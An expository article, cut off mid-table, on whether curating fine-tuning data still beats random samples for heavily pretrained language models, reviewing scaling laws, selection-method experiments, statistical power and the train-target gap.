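# Diminishing returns to fine-tuning data curation after large-scale pretraining, and the risks of saturation

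## Pretraining, fine-tuning, and what can saturate

Fine-tuning data curation means choosing, filtering and cleaning the examples used to further train a language model after pretraining, its first and very large round of training. Developers put considerable effort into curation because these later stages turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Several studies have found that, after extensive pretraining, carefully chosen examples do little better than examples drawn at random from the same collection. Others have found that heavily trained models gain less from further training and suffer more damage from it. Saturation is a state in which more or better training input yields little further gain. Quite different things can saturate, so each use of the word should specify which one is meant.

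### Training in two stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights: millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how far off the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The gradient then gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training shifts all the weights a short way against the gradient and repeats the process on the next batch of text:

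new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A higher learning rate makes each training step change the weights more, so the model adapts faster but loses some of what it had already learned. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models at several learning rates in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, and the higher rates did more damage to the models' predictions of ordinary web text.

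Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and an instruction example is a request paired with such an answer. Fine-tuning uses the loss and gradient in the same way as pretraining, but on different data and at a different scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report from Meta, describes pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens, followed by several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each combined with training on people's preferences between answers. Meta also added its safety measures at this later stage. Some developers add continued pretraining between the two stages, which applies the pretraining objective to billions of tokens from a new domain, such as medicine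 or law.

### Overtrained models

A developer with a fixed computing budget can spend it on a larger model or on more text. To find the best division, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

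L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model sees more tokens. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, or about 20 tokens per parameter in practice. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger, on the same computing budget.

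The third term shows diminishing returns in their simplest form. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fitted values as B ≈ 410.7 and β ≈ 0.28. With those values, each doubling of the tokens removes about 18% of what remains of the third term. Going from 160 to 320 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.053. Going from 7.5 to 15 trillion lowers it by about 0.018, a third of the benefit for 47 times as many added tokens. The second figure is only an illustration, because it extrapolates well beyond the runs used to fit the formula. Under the formula, the loss keeps falling as tokens are added, but ever more slowly.

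Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Such models are called overtrained, though the term does not imply a fault. The guide minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model is cheaper to run for every query, so a developer who expects many queries has good reason to spend extra on training one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small model from the Chinese company Bilibili, credits the recent progress of models with one to three billion parameters partly to this practice. Of the models discussed below, Alibaba's Qwen3 family has gone furthest past the guide. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that every model in the family, including the smallest, was trained on over 30 trillion tokens in the first phase of pretraining alone.

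| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Index-1.9B | 1.9 billion | 2.8 trillion | about 1,470 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | over 30 trillion | over 50,000 |

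### A million examples and a budget of 10,000

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on 10,000 instruction examples selected from large pools. One of their base models was Llama-3-8B, which is overtrained, and one of their pools was OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of just over a million examples from 16 sources. Its examples average 354 tokens, so 10,000 of them contain about 3.5 million tokens, or one for every four million that Llama-3-8B was pretrained on. Three passes over the data in batches of 128 amount to about 230 weight updates.

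That small dose had a large effect. The base model averaged 43.2 on a set of tests covering reasoning, mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples picked at random it averaged about 53, and after fine-tuning on the whole pool 57.2. The ten points between 43 and 53 are the value of fine-tuning as such. Curation has to earn its keep above 53. (The budget of 10,000 suits research more than industry: *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) puts the instruction datasets in practical use at 300,000 examples to several million.)

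The team can curate in three common ways. Filtering removes examples that fail a standard, such as duplicates, garbled text or answers in the wrong language, and keeps all the rest. Subset selection fixes the number of examples first, say 10,000, then picks the best by quality, difficulty or how well they cover the pool. Setting a mixture determines each source's share of the training data, such as 30% mathematics and 20% code. These methods are easy to combine. For Llama 3's pretraining, Meta removed duplicate pages and lines, ran classifiers that scored text for quality, and settled on a mixture of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

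*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a structure common to all of these. A utility function gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to determine whether to include the example and how many times. The utility function can be as crude as a character count, or it can be a second model's estimate of how much an example resembles a Wikipedia article.

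To learn whether curation was worth the effort, the team needs a random baseline, which is the same base model fine-tuned in the same way on 10,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool. Comparing the curated model with the untouched base model would credit curation with the ten points that any 10,000 examples would have brought. Comparing it with a model trained on a different number of examples would confuse the effect of data choice with the effect of data quantity. The random baseline is also stronger than it sounds because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a random sample preserves the pool's variety, whereas selecting by score tends to favour one kind of example. A random sample also costs nothing to draw, while *Chasing Random* (2024), a comparison of selection strategies across datasets and budgets, found that selection often costs more than fine-tuning on everything.

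Beating a single random sample is weak evidence that curation helps, because random samples vary. Xia and colleagues drew five for Llama-3-8B, and the resulting averages ran from 51.6 to 54.0. A curated set that scored 54 would beat the worst sample by more than two points but only match the best. Sets with equal numbers of examples can also contain different amounts of text, because some scoring methods favour long answers and others short ones. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares selection with training on the entire pool, which tests whether a team should discard data at all. Its answer depends on the train-target gap, the mismatch between the uncurated training data and the data used to evaluate the model.

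### Four things that saturate

Claims of saturation in this literature are about at least four different quantities, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

Scores on later tasks can level off while pretraining performance is still improving. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) showed this for image recognition, with more than 4,800 experiments on networks of ten million to ten billion parameters. Accuracy on more than 20 other image tasks at first rose with accuracy on the pretraining task, then flattened. In an extreme case, a better score on the later task required a worse one in pretraining. These were image classifiers, so the result doesn't show that language models follow the same pattern.

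The gain from more pretraining tokens can also shrink. *EvoLM* (2025) tested language models of up to four billion parameters after increasing amounts of pretraining. The average test accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model rose from about 46% to 52% between 20 and 80 billion tokens, but the next 80 billion added less than a percentage point. Gains slowed in fine-tuned versions as well. On one measure of problem solving, accuracy rose from 8% at 20 billion pretraining tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion. The study found that saturation began at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. This range is unlikely to hold for all models, since OLMo-1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, was still improving at 3 trillion tokens on the tests that Springer and colleagues used.

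The advantage of curated over random data is the difference in performance between two fine-tuned models. It can fall to zero while both models improve greatly over the base model, so its disappearance does not mean that fine-tuning has stopped working. Xia and colleagues found that several selection methods lost their advantage on a reasoning test when the data pool grew to a million examples, but this result concerns pool size and is little evidence about the effect of pretraining. Meta's work on Llama 3 provides more direct evidence about the base model. Near the end of pretraining, its researchers added the practice problems that accompany two mathematics tests. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one test and 6.4% on the other, while the 405-billion-parameter model's gains were negligible. More capable models therefore seem to benefit less from targeted examples. However,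 the smaller model was trained on far more tokens per parameter, about 1,875 compared with 39 for the larger one. "Extensive pretraining" can mean a large amount of training in total or relative to the model's size, and this evidence suggests that the two may have different effects.

The set of features a network has learned can also stop growing. A feature is a pattern the network detects in its input and uses to make predictions, such as the grammatical subject of a sentence or the edge of an object in a picture. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) reports experiments in which separate training runs learned different useful features and no single run learned them all. This may happen because training strengthens only features that lower the current loss, and a feature that duplicates the work of existing ones barely lowers it, even if it would be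 valuable for a future task. A network in this condition could keep reducing its loss by making better use of the features it has, so its loss curve would not show that the set had stopped growing.

### Two meanings of contamination

Contamination has two meanings in this field, and they call for different remedies. The first is contaminated fine-tuning data. Suppose 100 of the team's 10,000 examples contain wrong answers, corrupted text or helpful replies to dangerous requests, whether someone planted them or they came from a careless source. The harm is to the model, which may learn to imitate them.

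Suppose the 100 examples are accurate and harmless but come from the test the team will use to measure its model. This is test-set contamination. It may not harm the model, but it makes the measurement misleading, because the score rises without a matching rise in ability. Albalak and colleagues therefore list removing suspected test data among the purposes of data selection, alongside better performance and lower cost. Test data can also leak into pretraining, where nobody can read through trillions of tokens to find it. Such a leak can look like saturation. If the base model was trained on the test questions, its score starts high, and neither curated nor random examples can raise it much.

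### Hard to improve, easy to harm

Even if 10,000 carefully chosen examples leave the team's model about where 10,000 random ones would, a few bad examples may still matter, because fine-tuning can do real damage to heavily pretrained models. In some experiments, longer pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse, a result that Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining.

"Hard to improve" can describe two conditions. A model may have little left to learn, so its scores stay flat because they are already close to what the task allows. Or it may have plenty left to learn but have lost plasticity, the capacity to improve on a new task with further training, so its scores stay flat well below that level. Being easy to harm is a third condition, and neither of the other two obviously implies it. The model learns from good and bad examples through the same gradient steps, at the same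 learning rate, so it is unclear how a model that is hard to improve could be easy to harm.

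## What happens when curated fine-tuning data is compared with a random sample

The claim that better data barely improves a heavily pretrained model rests largely on comparisons between curated data and random samples. In October 2024, Xia and colleagues compared six published selection methods with random samples, which did as well as nearly all of them. Later studies have found both similar results and clear exceptions, mostly involving a known target, a data pool of uneven quality or a very small model.

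### Six methods and five random samples

None of the six methods relies on a stronger model as a judge, because paying a model such as GPT-4 to grade a million examples would cost too much. Four of them measure the quality of single examples. Cross-entropy selection takes the examples on which the base model has the highest loss. SelectIT prompts the model to rate each example from 1 to 5 and adjusts the rating for the model's confidence. LESS compares gradients, and favours an example if a training step on it should also lower the loss on a set of target examples. IFD, short for Instruction-Following Difficulty, is a ratio:

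IFD = loss on the answer given the instruction / loss on the answer alone

A high ratio means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer, which is treated as a sign of difficulty. The other two methods measure variety. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples that differ most from those already in the set, and ZIP builds a set that compresses poorly, since repetitive text compresses well.

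Xia and colleagues applied each method to OpenHermes 2.5 and to about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 10,000 selected examples. The scores below are averages over the same set of tests.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
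|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.2 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Random, worst to best of five | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

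Of the 24 curated sets, ten did worse than the worst random sample, nine fell within the random range, and five beat the best random sample, each by less than a point. The pattern was much the same with 50,000 examples, though DiverseEvol scored 60.7 on Qwen2-7B with OpenHermes, compared with 59.1 for the best random sample.

The choice of examples mattered, because some choices were harmful. Selection also caused large shifts between abilities that the averages don't show. On Qwen2-7B with OpenHermes, IFD selection raised the coding score to 68.5, above every random sample, but the factual knowledge score fell to 56.7, from about 68 with random data. The instructions it picked averaged only 42 tokens. To restore some variety, the researchers sorted the pool into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each. Cross-entropy selection then gained 4.9 points on Llama-3-8B and 3.2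 on Qwen2-7B, roughly matching a random sample.

LESS is designed to select data for a particular task, but Xia and colleagues wanted a general-purpose model and gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. Their experiment therefore tested LESS without the task-specific examples it was designed to use.

One simple rule, taking the longest examples from each cluster, did beat random selection for Llama-3-8B. The model scored 56.2 with data from OpenHermes and 55.5 with data from WildChat, two to three points above the random averages. The rule did not improve Qwen2-7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that long texts help weaker base models most, but part of Llama's gain may come simply from training on more text.

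### The smallest gain a comparison can detect

"No better than random" can mean that a method has no advantage, or that the experiment was too noisy to reveal one. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, or typical chance variation in its score, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 95% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error of a model's score is about one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Comparing the models question by question reduces this error, since they tend to fail on the same questions. Without question-by-question comparison, a researcher would need about 7,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

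The choice of training examples adds a second source of noise, which more test questions cannot remove. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on five random samples from OpenHermes, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. They trained only one model on each curated set. If curated runs vary as much as random ones, the gap between one curated run and the average of five random runs has a standard error of about one point. ZIP scored 52.9 in this setting, against a random average of 53.0, which is compatible with a true effect of nearly three points in either direction.

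Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test for each method on each model and pool. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the method were no better than random selection. The lowest of the 24 p-values was 0.30, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test seems to have had little power. As they describe it, it ranked scores from different benchmarks together, and a single model could score above 80 in school mathematics and below 40 in following instructions. Gaps of that size would hide a difference of one or two points between methods.

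The experiment is good evidence against a large and dependable advantage for these six methods, but it cannot rule out an advantage of about one point. Whether one point would be worth having depends partly on how much computation selection requires, and these methods require a lot. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight A100 processors to choose its examples, and ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000.

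### Selecting for a known target

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found more support for curation, using pools of up to 5.8 million examples. Most of the methods it tested also did worse than random selection. The exception was RDS+, which uses a form of representation-based data similarity to select examples that resemble the tasks the model will face.

RDS+ starts with a few query examples from each target task, between 8 and 500 in this study. The researchers run every query and every pool example through a language model. For each token, the model's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that reflects the text up to that point. RDS+ combines the hidden states of an example into one list by a weighted average, in which token i of L has the weight

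wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the text. The similarity between a query and a pool example is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is highest when the lists point in the same direction. The method then cycles through the queries, adding the most similar remaining example for each, until the training set is full. With several target tasks, it cycles through the tasks as well. Averaging the similarity scores across tasks instead lowered the final result from 50.9 to 47.9, apparently because examples for school mathematics had higher similarity scores and displaced those for open-ended chat.

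The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples and tested it on seven tasks. RDS+ averaged 50.9. A plain random sample averaged 44.5, and a balanced one, with equal numbers from each source where possible, averaged 47.5. RDS+ also beat the mixture that human experts put together for the Tülu 2 models, which scored 49.5. Selecting the examples with the highest loss gave 36.6, and IFD gave 35.7.

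RDS+ did better with a larger pool. When the researchers selected 10,000 examples for one task at a time, it beat balanced random selection by 4.2 points with a pool of 200,000 and by 9.4 points with the full 5.8 million. Several other methods got worse as the pool grew. A larger pool contains more close matches to a target, but also more odd examples that a loss-based score can select. LESS, now with a proper target, beat balanced random selection by two points on the smaller pool. Calculating gradients for the full pool would have taken too much compute.

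More than half of RDS+'s average lead of 3.4 points on Llama 2 7B comes from one test, GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, where RDS+ scored 35.2 and balanced random selection scored 21.8. That gap is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the questions. RDS+ also led by 2.9 points on the coding test, but that test has 148 problems, so each score has a standard error of almost four points.

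The benefit of curation also depends heavily on the choice of target. When the queries used for selection came from WildChat instead of the target tasks, the advantage over balanced random selection almost vanished. Queries from Arena Hard, a set of demanding user requests, worked nearly as well as the real targets on Llama 2 7B. In a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B and a different pool, selecting with the same Arena Hard queries produced a model that scored seven points below one trained on randomly selected data. It improved on requests like those in Arena Hard, but its scores on two question-answering tests fell by about 20 points. Developers who can describe the intended use accurately have good reason to select data for it. For a general-purpose assistant, selecting for the wrong target may be worse than selecting at random.

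RDS+ also requires computation to run the whole pool through a model. The researchers found that this was worthwhile only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. When selecting 10,000, it would have been better to use the same computation to train on a larger random sample.

### Gains in loss and in robot control

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, also select for a known target, but their measure of success is the loss on target data. Their method relies on a symmetry in gradient training. Take a small training step, with learning rate η, on a pool example x. The loss on a target example z then falls by approximately

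η × (gradient on z · gradient on x)

The dot product in the middle has the same value in either order, so a step on z would lower the loss on x by about the same amount. The researchers can therefore find which of thousands of pool examples would help with the target without training on each one. They train briefly on the target examples, measure which pool examples' predictions change most, and select those.

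They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,024 to 8,192 examples from a pool of 36,864 and repeated each experiment ten times with fresh samples. Every model received the same number of training steps, and they tuned the learning rate for random samples, which favoured that baseline. In most cases their method gave a lower loss on the target than existing selection methods. The version in their main results draws half of its examples at random to keep the set varied. Loss can fall slightly without changing a model's answers, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. But because loss is this sensitive and the test set had 10,000 examples, the design can detect gains that a test of 500 questions would miss.

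In robotics, curation can remove harmful data. Developers can train a robot's control policy, the model that determines its actions, to imitate recorded demonstrations. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the robot's success. The method has the trained robot attempt the task, records successes and failures, and traces the robot's actions back to the demonstrations that made them more likely. On a simulated benchmark, training on less than a third of the demonstrations was enough for state-of-the-art performance. On real robots, the method also improved the fine-tuning of generalist policies, which are pretrained on many tasks.

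Some of the demonstrations made the robot perform worse, even though all of them showed successful attempts. A person may complete a task in a way that the robot cannot reliably copy, and the imitation loss does not reflect this. Agia and colleagues found that curation helped with collections of mixed quality. Their result shows that pretraining doesn't make curation useless in general, but it may not apply to a language model with a pool of mostly sound instruction examples.

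### Difficulty and coverage

Many selection methods are based on the assumption that a model learns more from hard examples than easy ones. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. One was the model's loss on an example. Others tracked how the model's confidence in the right answer, or its gradients, changed during training. The researchers selected between 1% and 75% of three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

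They chose these sets because fine-tuning on them improved both models by at least ten points, so a failure to beat random selection could not mean that the models had nothing to learn from fine-tuning. Random samples were still competitive at every size and often the best. For most methods, including random selection, accuracy levelled off by the time the model had trained on half of the data, so the other half was largely redundant, regardless of which half it was. Wang and colleagues would call this acceleration, because a smaller set shortens training without improving the final model.

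Pandia and colleagues attribute the strength of random samples to coverage, meaning how well a selection represents the whole pool. To measure it, they sorted the pool into clusters of similar examples. If P(j) is cluster j's share of the pool and Q(j) its share of the selection, the mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j) log(P(j)/M(j)) + ½ Σ Q(j) log(Q(j)/M(j)), with M = (P + Q)/2

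Divergence is zero when every cluster has the same share in the selection as in the pool. Random samples had the lowest divergence in every setting. Higher divergence was associated with lower accuracy across methods and sample sizes, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage. Larger selections resemble the pool more closely and also give the model more training data, so sample size alone would produce some of the correlation. The researchers leave open whether higher divergence causes lower accuracy.

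More direct evidence comes from a method that optimises only coverage, by taking one random example from each of many clusters. On the multiple-choice sets it did about as well as random selection, which already covers such uniform pools. The researchers then selected from 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of mathematics, code, chat and other material. They trained OLMo 2 7B on selections of five sizes and ran three tests, and the coverage method scored best in 10 of the 15 comparisons. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge with about 14,000 questions, it beat random selection at all five sizes, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The standard error is about 0.4 points, so the advantage looks real but small.

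The Tülu 3 results also show that selected data can do much worse than a random sample. With 1% of the data, the examples with the highest loss gave a score of 11.5 on a reasoning test, against 47.4 for a random sample. The plateau did not extend to writing code, where the best quarter of the data gave a score of 40.2, against 45.9 for the full set.

### The best data depends on the model and the source

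The value of a training example can also depend on which model learns from it. For *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had two large models write solutions to about 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they kept either the most or the least probable solution, as measured with the smaller model being trained (the student). Less probable solutions differ more from what the student would have written itself, so they contain more that is new to it.

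After one pass through the data, the probable solutions gave better results on almost every test, for student models of every size. After five passes, the pattern had reversed for the larger models. The table shows on how many of ten tests each choice did better.

| Student | Probable solutions better | Improbable solutions better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
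| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Dang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model, a linear classifier that learns from a teacher. If w₀ stands for the student's initial weights and w* for the teacher's, training ends at

w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

where P keeps only the part of the gap between teacher and student that the data reveal and the student has the capacity to represent. Improbable solutions reveal more of the gap, but a small student cannot use the additional part. Real language models are not linear classifiers, so the formula illustrates the idea without proving that it explains the results.

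The size of the differences is more informative than the count. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.6 after training on probable solutions and 44.4 after training on improbable ones. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 92.0 and 93.0, a difference smaller than the standard error. The researchers also reported the best of 20 saved versions of each model, which favours scores that are high by chance. The evidence is therefore strong that the wrong data harms small students, but much weaker that large ones benefit from improbable solutions. The main comparison had no random baseline. The students also differ in more than size, because the Qwen3 models come from a newer family with far more pretraining and the 7-billion-parameter student is specialised for mathematics.

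The source of the data also affects how much filtering helps. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CuratorKIT, a tool that generates question-and-answer examples with one language model and filters them with another. One filter rejects answers unsupported by the source text, and the other rejects answers of low general quality. To test the filters, the developers planted errors in 20% of the examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on filtered and unfiltered data and measured how closely each version's answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

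| Model that wrote the examples | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.016 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.003 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.003 |

Filtering helped most when the weakest model had written the data. Replacing that model with the strongest one raised the unfiltered score by 0.051, three times the largest gain from filtering. The fine-tuned model was the same throughout, so its pretraining cannot explain these apparent diminishing returns to curation. The examples had improved, which left the filters less to remove. The figures may understate the value of filtering, because the two filters together rejected 58 to 67% of examples, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the remainder with the full unfiltered set instead of a random sample of equal size.

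### Whether pretraining is the cause

Most of these experiments compare different data on the same base model, so they can't show whether extensive pretraining is the reason curation has only a small advantage. A small advantage could also come from a redundant data pool, a poor selection method or an insensitive test.

A few studies include more than one base model. Xia and colleagues found that selecting data by length helped Llama-3-8B but not Qwen2-7B, which started with higher scores. But higher scores don't necessarily mean more pretraining, and Llama-3-8B is itself overtrained. The results in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* are consistent with diminishing returns, since RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points on Llama 2 7B but by only 1.4 on Llama 3.1 8B, which had much more pretraining.

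However, the pools changed along with the models. About 94% of the pool for Llama 2 came from two families of general instruction data, so a random sample contained little mathematics, the area where RDS+ gained most. In the pool for Llama 3.1, about 60% of the examples were mathematical. A plain random sample therefore contained many of them, and it beat RDS+ on the school mathematics test by 3.6 points. The researchers also selected a larger share of the second pool, 20% instead of 6%, which reduces how much two selections can differ.

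Another experiment in the same study points the other way. The researchers used eight models to select data with RDS+ from one pool of 100,000 examples, then fine-tuned eight base models on each of the resulting sets. Sensitivity to the choice of set did not simply decline with more pretraining. Scores from the best and worst sets differed by 3.0 points for Llama 2 7B, by 7.5 for the more heavily pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and by only 1.1 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison has no random baseline, though, and some of the spread must be noise.

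For a direct test, researchers would take one model saved at several points during its pretraining, fine-tune each saved version separately on curated and random data from the same pool, and measure whether the advantage of curation shrinks as pretraining continues. None of the studies above did this. It would take many runs, because it measures a difference between two differences. If each run varies by 0.9 points, as the random samples for Llama-3-8B did, detecting a one-point decline between two saved versions would take about 25 runs for each combination of version and data, or 100 in total. Fine-tuning a model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on one H100 processor, so the training would take only about 50 hours, not counting selection and testing.

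## When curation improves the final model and when it only saves training

A model trained on curated data may outscore one trained on uncurated data because curation produces a better final model, or because it speeds up progress towards the same one. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang and colleagues call the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. A single score after a fixed amount of training is not enough to distinguish them, yet most published comparisons consist of such scores. Acceleration only saves computation, since a developer with more compute could reach the same model by training on more of the raw pool.

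Let E(w, n) be the error on the target after training on n examples chosen by policy w, and let E(w, ∞) be the error it approaches as n grows without limit. Then:

advancement: E(curated, ∞) < E(uncurated, ∞)

acceleration: the curated policy reaches a given error with a smaller n

A curation policy can both improve the final model and save training. "Uncurated" means training on equal shares from every source when a team sets a mixture, and on the whole pool when it selects examples.

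### Why no selection wins without a gap

Suppose a team has unlimited examples and its training finds the weights that minimise the training loss. Training on uncurated data then gives the lowest possible average loss over the distribution the data came from. If the team judges the model by the same loss on the same distribution, no other weights can do better, so training on selected examples can at best match the uncurated model. Curation can improve the final model only if there is a train-target gap and the pool contains examples that can reduce it.

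Stated this way, the argument is almost a tautology, and its strength depends on how well its assumptions hold. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is far from having unlimited data, and developers usually care more about correct answers than about low loss. The argument also allows curated data to do better at small budgets, as long as its lead fades as the budget grows. It therefore does not explain why Xia and colleagues found no clear advantage for curated data over random samples even at 10,000 examples.

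Wang and colleagues also analyzed a case where the pool's labels differ from the target's, using a perceptron, a simple classifier that divides examples into two classes with a flat boundary. The pool's labels follow one boundary, and the target's follow another at an angle φ to it. A classifier trained on the whole pool learns the pool's boundary and misclassifies a share φ/π of target examples. If selection removes the examples whose labels conflict with the target, the classifier learns a boundary halfway between the two, and its error falls to φ/(2π). At 60 degrees, this reduces the error from 33% to 17%, an improvement that adding more uncurated data could not match. At zero degrees, where the two boundaries are the same, no selection did better than the whole pool.

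Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, reached a similar limit by a different method. They treat the target as a sum of patterns that a model learns in order of strength, where the strength of the k-th pattern falls as k^−b. After training for a time t, the number of patterns learned grows as t^(ρ/b), where ρ depends on how the model trains. A selection rule fixed in advance can multiply that number by a constant for a while, but it does not change the exponent. An ideal rule that kept dropping whatever the model had already learned would raise the exponent to ρ. With ρ = 1 and b = 2, training 100 times as long would then teach 100 times as many patterns instead of 10 times as many. Zhang and Du only sketch their proof, and they acknowledge that no practical method could follow the ideal rule exactly. But their result suggests that rules that adapt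 during training could help more than the one-off selection that most fine-tuning studies test.

### Measuring the gap before curating

The train-target gap is a property of distributions, which nobody can observe directly. Wang and colleagues estimate it from one training run on uncurated data. The idea is that a model trained on the right distribution should fit the target about as well as it fits its own training data. For each part j of the target, they compute

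dⱼ(θ) = ŵⱼ × (loss of θ on target part j) − Σ wₖ × (loss of θ on training source k)

Here θ is a model, ŵⱼ is the weight of part j in the target, wₖ is the share of source k in the training data, and the sum covers the sources matched to part j. Some text is simply harder to predict, which would create a difference in loss even without a gap. To remove this effect, they subtract the same quantity for a reference model that has not trained on the data in question:

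Δ = Σ |dⱼ(θ_uncurated) − dⱼ(θ_reference)|

Suppose a team trains on general web text and wants a model for medical questions, so there is one target part and one source. After the uncurated run, the loss is 2.4 on medical questions and 2.0 on the training text, a difference of 0.4. The reference model's losses are 2.7 and 2.6, a difference of 0.1. The medical questions are therefore 0.1 harder to begin with, and Δ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

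With a single part and source, Δ is simply the difference between the improvements in training loss and target loss over the reference model. In this run, the training loss fell by 0.6 and the target loss by 0.3, so Δ measures how much of what the model learned did not carry over to the target.

Δ is never exactly zero, so the researchers compare it with the value from runs whose target is held-out data from the training distribution. They count it as a gap if it exceeds the average of those runs by more than three standard deviations. This threshold is lenient because repeated runs in the mixture experiments differed by only about 0.001. A Δ of 0.08 would have counted as a gap, even though the no-gap value itself drifted between 0.003 and 0.076 during training. The gaps the researchers created were far larger than these values, and most were visible after a tenth of the training budget.

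### Mixtures and selection with and without a gap

For the mixture experiments, they trained models with 160 million parameters on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and articles from seven sources. They compared equal shares of each source with five published methods for setting a mixture, and ran everything five times. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

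| Setting | Δ | Equal shares | Five curated mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap: the target weights all seven sources equally | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66–20.17 |
| The target is a source missing from the pool | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17–41.08 |
| The pool is so small that some sources repeat | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02–28.24 |

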